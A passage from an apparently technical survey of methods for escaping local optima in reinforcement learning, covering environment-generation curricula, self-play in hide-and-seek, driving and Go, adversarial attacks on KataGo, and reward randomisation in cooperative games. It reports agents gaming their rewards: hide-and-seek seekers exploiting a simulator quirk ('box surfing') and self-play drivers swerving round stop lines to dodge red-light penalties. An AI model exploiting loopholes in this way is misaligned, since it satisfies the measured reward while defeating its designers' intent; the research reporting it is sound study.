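Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used a rougher measure of difficulty. Their agent is a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. It earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting and using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls, which ends the episode. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

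POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one walker. It starts with flat ground and a walker with random weights, and trains every walker on its own course with evolution strategies. At intervals, it copies courses on which the walker already scores at least 200 and randomly changes the copies, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are far too hard or too easy, and it favours courses unlike those it already has. When the list is full, it drops the oldest course.

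POET also regularly tests each walker on the other courses. If a walker outscores a course's current walker, a copy of it replaces the current one.

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a copy of the course with small stumps, where the same crouching walker often stumbled. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to flat ground, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation, and its gait did not change substantively over 3,000 iterations without transfer.

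The stumps moved the walker into another basin, as the temporary change of reward did in the two-step task, and it stayed there after the stumps were removed. This is one direct example of a detour leading out of a local optimum, but a new network trained on flat ground might have learned to stand anyway.

### Could simpler training solve the same courses?

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each one, using the same network design and learning algorithm. They made five attempts per course, and the best score in any attempt was 39.6. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling. POET's walkers scored above 230 with the same network design, so the new walkers' low scores were not due to a limit on the policies the network could express.

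They then tried a simple curriculum on another set of courses. A walker began on flat ground and, whenever it scored 200, moved to a slightly harder course with obstacles closer to those of the target course. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but failed for the two harder ones. In the hardest class, the gaps were at least twice as wide as in the standard "hardcore" version of the task, and the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough.

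The comparison favours POET in two ways. The curriculum had the same number of training steps as the line of courses and walkers that led to POET's solution, but POET was also training walkers on other branches, up to 20 at a time. The target courses were ones that POET had happened to solve, and it may not reach a course chosen in advance.

A better-controlled test switched off only the transfer between existing pairs in POET. Three such runs solved no courses in the hardest class, whereas the ordinary runs solved several. Transfer was therefore needed to solve the hardest courses, although it may have helped by speeding up learning as well as by freeing stuck walkers. In each ordinary run, about half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts replaced the walker on a course.

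### Using a second agent to estimate regret

POET changes its courses at random and discards the unsuitable ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a network to generate levels. A generator rewarded whenever the agent fails learns to build impossible mazes. Their method, PAIRED, avoids this by adding a second agent.

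The agent the researchers want to train is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. Both attempt each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for a large difference and the protagonist for a small one. In an impossible maze both agents earn 0, so the generator also earns 0. If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the generator earns 0.7. When faster solutions earn higher returns, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes tend to get harder as the protagonist improves.

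Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a point where it cannot gain by changing its policy, and the generator and antagonist cannot gain by changing theirs, even together. Training may never reach that point. The antagonist is also an imperfect substitute for the best policy. For example, if the protagonist and antagonist both always choose A in the two-step task, the estimated regret is 0 but the true regret is 1, so the generator gets no reward for presenting the task on which they are stuck.

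Protagonist agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth they had never seen in 40% of trials. Agents whose level generator was rewarded when they failed solved it in 10%, and agents trained on random levels never did. On another unseen maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. These results are evidence only of better generalisation.

### Replaying levels with high estimated regret

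A level generator takes time to learn. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, studied a simpler method, prioritised level replay, which generates levels at random and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In some episodes, the agent tries a new level, which the program scores and may store. In the others, the agent trains on a stored level, and the program updates that level's score. In the researchers' improved version, the agent learns only from stored levels and tries new ones only so that the program can score them.

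One of their regret estimates is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus the return its value network predicts. If the agent once earned 0.9 on a level where the network predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. But if the agent has never found the better solution, its highest return is too low and so is the estimate.

On unseen mazes, agents trained with replay for 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion, which is evidence that they learned faster and generalised better. In a car-racing game, PAIRED's generator came to favour simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy tracks. Replay beat both PAIRED and random sampling on 20 unseen tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The improved version of replay did better than the original on these tracks, despite learning from half as much data.

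### What the usual scores measure

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these estimates track regret or learnability. They used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers to a goal using a distance sensor, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. The estimate based on the highest past return did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Another common estimate, based on how far returns exceed the value network's predictions, correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored highly. The researchers suspect that the network predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

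They also examined which levels each method kept. The table includes ACCEL, which extends replay by making small changes to high-scoring levels, and the paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability.

| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, highest past return | 0.02 | 84% |
| Replay, returns above prediction | 0.01 | 85% |
| ACCEL, highest past return | 0.01 | 97% |
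| All levels sampled at random | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The levels that replay and ACCEL stored were barely more learnable than random ones, and the agent could already solve most of them. The 0.22 in the last row is expected because Sampling for Learnability selects levels by this measure. It periodically runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest s(1 − s), and trains the policy on them.

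When four robots shared a map, Sampling for Learnability outperformed random sampling, but replay and ACCEL did not. With a single robot, all the methods solved similar proportions of 10,000 random solvable levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better when each method was tested on the levels where its own policy did worst. The benefit was therefore greater reliability on rare, difficult levels. The experiments did not test whether the methods help policies escape local optima.

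Choosing levels by regret itself worked better than choosing them by estimates of regret. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues could restrict the choice to solvable levels and rank them by how often the agent failed, which is close to true regret. This worked about as well as choosing by learnability. When unsolvable levels were not excluded, the same ranking filled training with them and performed poorly.

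It is unclear why replay beat random sampling for Jiang and colleagues but often did not for Rutherford and colleagues. The tasks differ, and Rutherford and colleagues tuned the basic learning algorithm for random sampling, then used the same settings for every method, which may have favoured random sampling. But they spent more runs tuning replay and ACCEL than tuning their own method, Sampling for Learnability. Their method also needs many extra test episodes, which run quickly in their simulator but would be slow on a physical robot.

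### Very large collections of tasks

DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), was an early attempt to train agents on a vast range of generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and the final agents showed broad ability on tasks held out from training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) followed with AdA, an agent that improved over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. On 30 new hand-written tasks, its scores rose about as steeply as those of human players.

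*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer test of whether varied training can overcome a deceptive reward. It generates two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the agent controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent also earns a small reward for bringing the two shapes closer together. The researchers trained a general agent for 5 billion timesteps on random puzzles selected by learnability. In preliminary runs, replay and ACCEL had done no better than random sampling.

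In one hand-made level, Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap to reach its goal. To gain speed, it must first back away, which lowers its reward. Agents trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion timesteps. The general agent, which had not been trained on the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and a little further training made it reliable. At a 5% success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 96% chance of including at least one success for the ordinary learning rule to reinforce.

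The general agent had far more training overall, and its Car-Ramp result comes from a single pre-training run. Still, the agents trained directly never succeeded, so it is unlikely that they were only somewhat slower. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was an exception, occurring on only 2 of the 74 hand-made levels. On most levels, general training helped by speeding up learning, but on one level with large obstacles the general agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

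### Generated environments for language models

Language models that use tools need environments too, such as a software project with tests or a shopping service with a database. *Agent World Model* (2026) argues that real services are poorly suited to training because many offer no suitable interface and training may require thousands of interactions with each. It uses a program to generate 1,000 environments in code, each with its own database, and runs 1,024 copies at every training step. *ASTRA* (2026) generates self-contained Python environments in which fixed rules check whether the model has succeeded.

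The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers several similar systems. In Scale-SWE, three language-model agents create each programming task. One builds the environment, another writes the tests and the third writes the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break command-line environments. If the environment worked beforehand, the fault should be repairable, which avoids one cause of impossible tasks.

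These systems mainly address the shortage of varied environments with checkable results, so the main argument for them is that they improve generalisation. A model might score higher after such training only because it has become more familiar with tools. Showing that it had escaped a poor strategy would require a comparison like Car-Ramp, in which a model fails when it trains directly on a task but succeeds after training on other tasks.

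A large supply also leaves the problem of choosing, because GRPO learns nothing from a task that the model always fails or always solves.

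## How competition between agents produces new strategies

PAIRED rewards a level generator for finding an agent's weaknesses. Thirty years earlier, *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used a similar idea to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer steps are better, and the best known network for 16 items had 60.

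Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks. He scored each one by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, and the higher-scoring half reproduced. One design, or a few equally good ones, spread through the population early, and progress usually stopped. The best network had 65 exchanges.

He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, scored by how many of them a nearby network failed to sort. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges.

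Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. First, if many networks share a flaw, the tests that expose it score well and multiply, so the flawed design loses its advantage. Second, testing became more efficient. Almost every network could sort most of the ordinary test inputs, so those inputs did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. By using a few hard tests per generation instead, Hillis could do much longer runs.

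Only the first reason concerns local optima, and the drop from 65 to 61 does not show how much each reason contributed. Hillis also tried varying the tests without evolving them but gave no figures for those runs, so it is unclear whether the tests had to target the networks' weaknesses or only had to change. He also started the networks with a pattern of 32 exchanges that most of the best known designs share.

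### A landscape that moves

So far, we have considered a single agent learning while the expected reward for each of its strategies stays fixed. If a second agent is learning too, those expected rewards change as the second agent changes its strategy.

Suppose a blocker joins the two-step task and, in a share w of episodes, removes the reward for choosing A twice. If p is the agent's probability of choosing A, the boundary between the basins of "always A" and the better "always B" is at p = 2/(3 − w).

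Now w depends on what the agent does. The blocker earns 1 when it blocks an agent that chose A twice, and each attempt subtracts 0.25 from its reward. An attempt therefore earns p² − 0.25 on average. At p = 0.9, this is 0.56, so training raises w. Once w passes 0.78, the boundary is above 0.9 and the gradient starts to lower p. The average reward for an attempt stays positive until p falls to 0.5. By then p is well below 2/3, so the agent will learn "always B" even if the blocker stops blocking.

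The blocker has to learn quickly for this to work, because p is rising in the meantime. At p = 0.99, w would have to exceed 0.98.

When both agents keep adapting, each one's progress gives the other a new problem. Researchers call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Agents can also cycle through the same few strategies, so an autocurriculum does not always lead to better play.

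### An opponent of matched strength

Self-play also gives the agent an opponent of its own strength, which helps even if the landscape does not change. A beginner that beats an expert once in 10,000 games is on a plateau, because almost every batch of games contains no win. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, the rate at which learnability is highest. A series of increasingly strong fixed opponents could provide the same benefit, but they would not adapt to exploit the agent's habits.

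A learning opponent can also become too strong. If the parasites defeat every network, all the networks get the same score and selection cannot favor the better ones, a problem known as disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) presents results on sorting networks which suggest that making the parasites less aggressive can help.

TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon, is an early example of how much a program can learn through self-play. Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that its network started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. It reached a strong intermediate level using a plain description of the board, but came close to the best human players only after Tesauro added hand-crafted features to the input. The games varied because of the dice as well as the opponent.

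In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues used self-play to train simulated robots. In their sumo task, two robots try to knock each other down or out of a ring. Humanoid robots learned to stand stably and to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge. The ring contained only the two robots, and Bansal and colleagues did not directly reward any of these moves.

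"Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" argues that self-play always provides the right level of difficulty, but its experiments show that this depends on how opponents are chosen. When two four-legged robots trained against each other's latest versions in a race, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable. Humanoid wrestlers that had faced only the latest opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that had faced opponents from the whole second half of training won 63%.

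The agents also needed a reward for basic skills such as standing, because they would almost never have won by chance. This reward faded out over the first 10–15% of training. When the researchers left the reward on, competition did not move the wrestlers away from the strategy it favoured. They learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and they lost clearly to wrestlers trained with the fading reward.

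Some of what the sumo agents learned was useful outside wrestling. In a simulated wind, a sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 timesteps at the weakest force and 123 at the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for an agent trained to walk. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a short summary of the project, exaggerates this difference by describing the walking agents as falling over immediately.

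### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) puts competing agents in a much richer environment. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

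A game lasts 240 timesteps. For the first 40%, nobody earns any reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earns 1 per timestep if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Agents earn no reward for touching or using objects.

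All the agents share one policy network, which the researchers trained with PPO. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Stage | New strategy | Approximate episodes from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
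| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box they are not using before they build | After stage 5 |

The counts are approximate. In a separate measurement with their default settings, Baker and colleagues found that agents took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach stage 4.

The change from stage 2 to stage 4 shows how an opponent can change which strategies earn the most reward. While the seekers could not use ramps, moving the ramps away would have taken the hiders time and gained them nothing. Once the seekers could climb in, a fort with a ramp nearby earned much less, and locking the ramps became worthwhile. The hiders' earlier strategy may have been about as good as possible against the seekers they faced at the time.

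The seekers were more like the stuck agents in earlier sections. Once the hiders had forts, seekers would have earned more by climbing a ramp, but they still had to discover how to do this through ordinary exploration, which took about 75 million episodes.

### How much did competition do?

Competition was not enough by itself; training also needed large batches. Runs with a batch size of 32,000 chunks, each containing 10 consecutive timesteps, needed only slightly more episodes to reach stage 4 than runs with the default of 64,000, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. The value network also needed information about the whole arena during training, including what the walls hid from the agents. A run without this information but with the same computing budget never got past ramp use.

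The environment mattered at least as much. Baker and colleagues removed sources of variation while keeping the batch size the same:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls and rooms | Starting positions | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 2 |
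| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | 2 |

The agents competed in all of these conditions. When there were random walls, all six stages appeared even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, single hiders learned to run away and, in some conditions, to carry boxes as shields.

Removing the walls reduces randomness, but it also removes ready-made parts of a fort. In another experiment, the researchers used a simpler arena with one fixed room, whose walls changed between episodes only in the position of the doors. The agents still went through four stages, and the hiders ended up pulling the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. A layout that makes forts easy to build may therefore matter as much as variety.

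Baker and colleagues trained agents on curiosity rewards instead of the hide-and-seek reward to see what they would learn without competition. When the curiosity reward depended only on where the boxes were, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When it depended on a fuller description, including the boxes' rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less. A curiosity method designed for such detailed descriptions did only slightly better. The researchers conclude that competition needs less human guidance about which parts of the environment are interesting.

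That is a reasonable conclusion, but the amount of movement is a crude measure of skill. The comparison also replaces the whole reward, so it does not isolate the effect of an opponent that learns. A more direct test would train new seekers against hiders that already build forts and no longer learn. If those seekers learned to use ramps as quickly as seekers whose opponents were still learning, the hiders' learning would have helped little except by producing the forts.

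### Skills outside the game

If competition taught the agents general skills with objects, they should learn related tasks faster. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek agents with curiosity-trained agents and untrained networks on five tests.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved behind a wall. In the fifth test, the agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what hiders do in every game. The hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score on this test as networks that started untrained, but learned a little more slowly.

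Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. Performance on the lock-and-return task improved steadily, and stage 6 agents did 20% better than stage 1 agents. On the tests that involved moving boxes into place, stage 1 agents, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. The researchers suspect that the skills are too entangled within the network to reuse easily. The six stages are strong evidence that the agents developed new strategies within the game, but weak evidence that their skills carry over to other tasks.

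### Self-play in traffic

The largest recent test of self-play outside games is in simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. A single network of 6 million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian.

Each of these agents earns reward for reaching its own destinations and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres, so they are not opponents in the way hiders and seekers are. The weights on these terms vary at random between agents, so some drive cautiously and others will run a red light. An agent has access to its own weights but not to those of other agents, so it has to cope with many kinds of driver, in traffic that changes as the shared policy improves.

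One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than 10 days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Although the policy was trained without any human driving data, it outscored the best earlier systems on three independent benchmarks, two of them based on recordings of real traffic. In a long simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but this figure is not comparable with accident rates on real roads because the same policy controlled all the other road users, with settings that put safety first.

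Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After a billion agent timesteps, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. This looks like slow progress across a plateau, but it is unclear from the test whether the cars improved because the traffic around them did or simply because they had more practice.

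The driving work also shows that self-play does not always set the right difficulty. As the drivers improved, most traffic became routine and the value network could predict how it would turn out, so most of the data had almost no effect on the policy. The researchers therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

Variety in the environment also matters in self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the driving score of agents trained without any human data rose from 0.31 with 10 maps to 0.60 with 100, 0.87 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 50,000. Agents trained alongside copies of themselves in every case, so the difference came from the number of maps. Like the Procgen tests on new levels, this is mainly evidence about generalisation. Gigaflow used only eight maps, but it randomly stretched,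 skewed and flipped them.

Matching Gigaflow's results has proved difficult. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of benchmark routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The gap shows that self-play with broadly similar rewards can produce much worse drivers. It does not refute Gigaflow's result, because their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving (57 years for one network and 630 for the other).

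All of this took place in simulation. Gigaflow also gives its drivers the positions of nearby vehicles directly, while a real car must work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses this with a simulator that supplies simple images instead. Self-play drivers may also settle on conventions that people do not share, which *SPACeR* (2025) describes as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads.

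### When the new strategy exploits a flaw

Baker and colleagues had expected hide-and-seek to end at stage 4, with the ramps locked away. The seekers got past this defence because of a quirk in the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and held on to it moved the box too, so it could ride across the arena and drop into a fort. The researchers call this box surfing.

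Box surfing got the seekers out of a losing position and earned them more reward, which is the kind of improvement that competition is supposed to produce. But the seekers learned something false about how boxes move, and the hiders then learned to defend against a danger that exists only in this simulator. Their defence was to lock every box, which teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to do.

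Competition discourages a flawed strategy only if an opponent can profit from the flaw. It rewards a strategy that beats the opponent by exploiting the simulator. To get rid of box surfing itself, the researchers would have had to change the physics, much as the designers of the CoastRunners agent would have had to change its reward.

Agents can also find unwanted strategies that obey the game's physics. In another version of the game, seekers tried to collect food and hiders tried to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still immobile, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

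The drivers trained by Sisask and colleagues found a similar loophole. They lost reward for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some drivers swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training simulator.

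Gigaflow's drivers rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its designers modelled the lights in nearly the same way. They do not know why the results differ. They suggest closing the loophole with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on a red light.

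## Where self-play gets stuck

In hide-and-seek, new strategies kept appearing because one team could always gain by changing its play. Self-play can also reach a point where neither side gains from a change, or the agents can keep changing without getting better.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected return against the other players' current strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

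An equilibrium is stricter than a local optimum in one respect, because no player can do better by changing strategy alone, however large the change. But this assumes the other players' strategies stay fixed, so there may be a better outcome that the players can reach only by changing together. If everyone in an office uses a clumsy file format, nobody gains by switching alone, but everyone would gain if they all switched at once.

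In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria then have the same expected result, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that result against any opponent. The danger is that training never reaches an equilibrium. When the players' interests overlap, some equilibria can have worse results than others, and training may reach a poor one.

Gradient training can also stop short of any equilibrium, at a point where no small change helps either player but a large one would.

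### Going round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and an agent plays rock 60% of the time and the other two actions 20% each. Against a copy of this agent, paper scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.4, so training moves the agent towards paper. Once it plays paper 60% of the time, scissors scores 0.4, so training moves it towards scissors and then, for the same reason, back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent seems to improve steadily even though it returns to its original strategy.

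Training against older versions of the agent can stop this cycling. If an agent trains against an equal mixture of the rock-heavy, paper-heavy and scissors-heavy versions, every action earns 0 on average, so the agent has no incentive to switch from one to the next. In fictitious play, an idealised form of this remedy, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, those averages converge to an equilibrium. Exact best responses can rarely be computed in large games, so practical methods only approximate fictitious play.

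Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Open-Ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games*, divide a game into a transitive part, where a single skill rating predicts who wins, and a cyclic part that works like rock-paper-scissors. Beating the latest opponent is progress only in the transitive part, so they build up a population of agents and train new members against a mixture of existing ones.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games are shaped like a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar skill. A varied population helps agents get through the wide middle. Near the narrow tip there is less cycling, so ordinary self-play should work better.

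AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of opponents. Its main agents played against current and past members of the league, and more often against those that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, so it could specialise in punishing a single mistake, much like the parasites in Hillis's work on sorting networks.

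### Weaknesses that neither player tests

In the 1990s, Pollack and Blair studied why self-play had worked so well for the backgammon program TD-Gammon. They trained a fairly strong network by a much cruder method, altering its weights at random and shifting them towards those of altered copies that beat it. They concluded that much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself. Self-play can end in what they called a mediocre stable state, where both players are weak but neither exposes the other's mistakes. In backgammon, the dice keep forcing the players into new positions, which makes this less likely.

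An agent that plays against itself can preserve a mistake. If it misjudges some kind of position, its opponent misjudges it too and has no reason to steer the game toward such positions. The training games then contain few examples that would correct the error.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports serious weaknesses of this kind in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves.

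Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early. They trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The paper calls this a cyclic attack because of the ring, not because the players cycle between strategies.

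Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose even to amateurs. Since KataGo beats top professionals, this is a rock-paper-scissors cycle involving a superhuman player. It counts against the expectation, based on the spinning-top picture, that comparisons involving very strong players should be mostly transitive. The picture may still hold among players who are all good at ordinary Go.

The result also shows that KataGo's training had not reached an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than a player would earn if both sides played perfectly. At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, exploitability is 0. Nobody can calculate it for Go, but an adversary's win rate sets a lower limit. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, split evenly between black and white, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 on a scale where a win is worth 1.

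### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers were already using the first. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, with positions that occur in the cyclic attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but the researchers found new attacks by training adversaries further against them. In one, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture.

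The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo could usually still beat all the earlier adversaries, so the players were not just cycling through the same strategies. Some versions looked robust because their own adversaries had failed to learn a good attack. The final adversary beat those versions too, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe.

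| KataGo network | Attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
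| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so they do not form a single trend. The defences gave some protection, especially when KataGo searched a lot. But attacks still took relatively little computation, since the separately trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% as much as the network it beat.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached professional level but still lost to cyclic attacks. Because changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. They suggest that playing a single opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may discourage the program from exploring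 and leave it in a "local equilibrium".

They did not test this explanation directly, for example by training a Go program from the start against many kinds of opponent. Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned about these positions, but missing experience cannot be the whole problem, because the defended networks saw many examples of the attack and still lost to slight variations that human players handle easily.

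The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results do not show whether later networks can withstand adversaries trained specifically against them.

### When nobody gains by cooperating first

In Go, a weakness at least gives some opponent a way to win. When players share interests, they can all get stuck doing badly because none of them can gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. An agent that chooses A gets a reward of 1 whatever its partner does. If both choose B, each gets 2, but an agent that chooses B alone gets −m. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B.

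If the partner plays A with probability a, choosing B earns on average

2(1 − a) − ma = 2 − (2 + m)a

This exceeds 1 only if a is below 1/(2 + m). At m = 10 the threshold is 1/12, so B is worth choosing only if the partner is more than about 92% likely to choose it too.

The penalty also shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the better equilibrium. Suppose both agents follow exact gradients in small steps, each adjusting its own probability of choosing B. At m = 10, they end up at B only if their two starting probabilities add up to more than 11/6. With random starting points, the chance of this is 2/(m + 2)², which is 1/2 at m = 0 and 1/72 at m = 10.

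Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper limit on this chance for stag hunts in general. For the payoffs used here, the limit is about 16%. They also ran PPO on similar games, with ten seeds for each of four penalties. PPO rarely found the better equilibrium, and found it less often as the penalty grew.

More exploration by each agent does not solve the problem. Even an agent that knows every payoff does best by choosing A when its partner chooses A. Random actions can also disrupt cooperation. If a partner prefers B but acts at random 20% of the time, it picks A 10% of the time, which is above the 1/12 threshold at which A becomes the better choice.

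### Changing the rewards to find cooperation

Tang and colleagues therefore use reward randomisation, which trains pairs of agents on versions of the game with randomly altered payoffs. It then tests every pair in the original game and continues training the best one there. In a stag hunt, some versions have little or no penalty for choosing B alone, so both agents can easily learn B. When the original rewards return, neither has a reason to switch. Temporarily changing the reward in the two-step task worked the same way.

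The researchers proved that if the payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, at least one of N runs finds the better equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. With ten runs, that probability is over 99%. The guarantee covers only the simple stag hunt, but they also tested the method on longer games.

In Monster-Hunt, two agents move around a small grid with two apples and a monster. An agent earns 2 for an apple, each agent earns 5 if they catch the monster together, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Reward randomisation consistently found a cooperative strategy that earned much more than the strategies found by ordinary training or several exploration methods. In one version of Agar.io, a game about eating smaller cells, reward randomisation scored 8.9, while training a population of agents on the unchanged rewards scored 3.3. Each experiment used three seeds.

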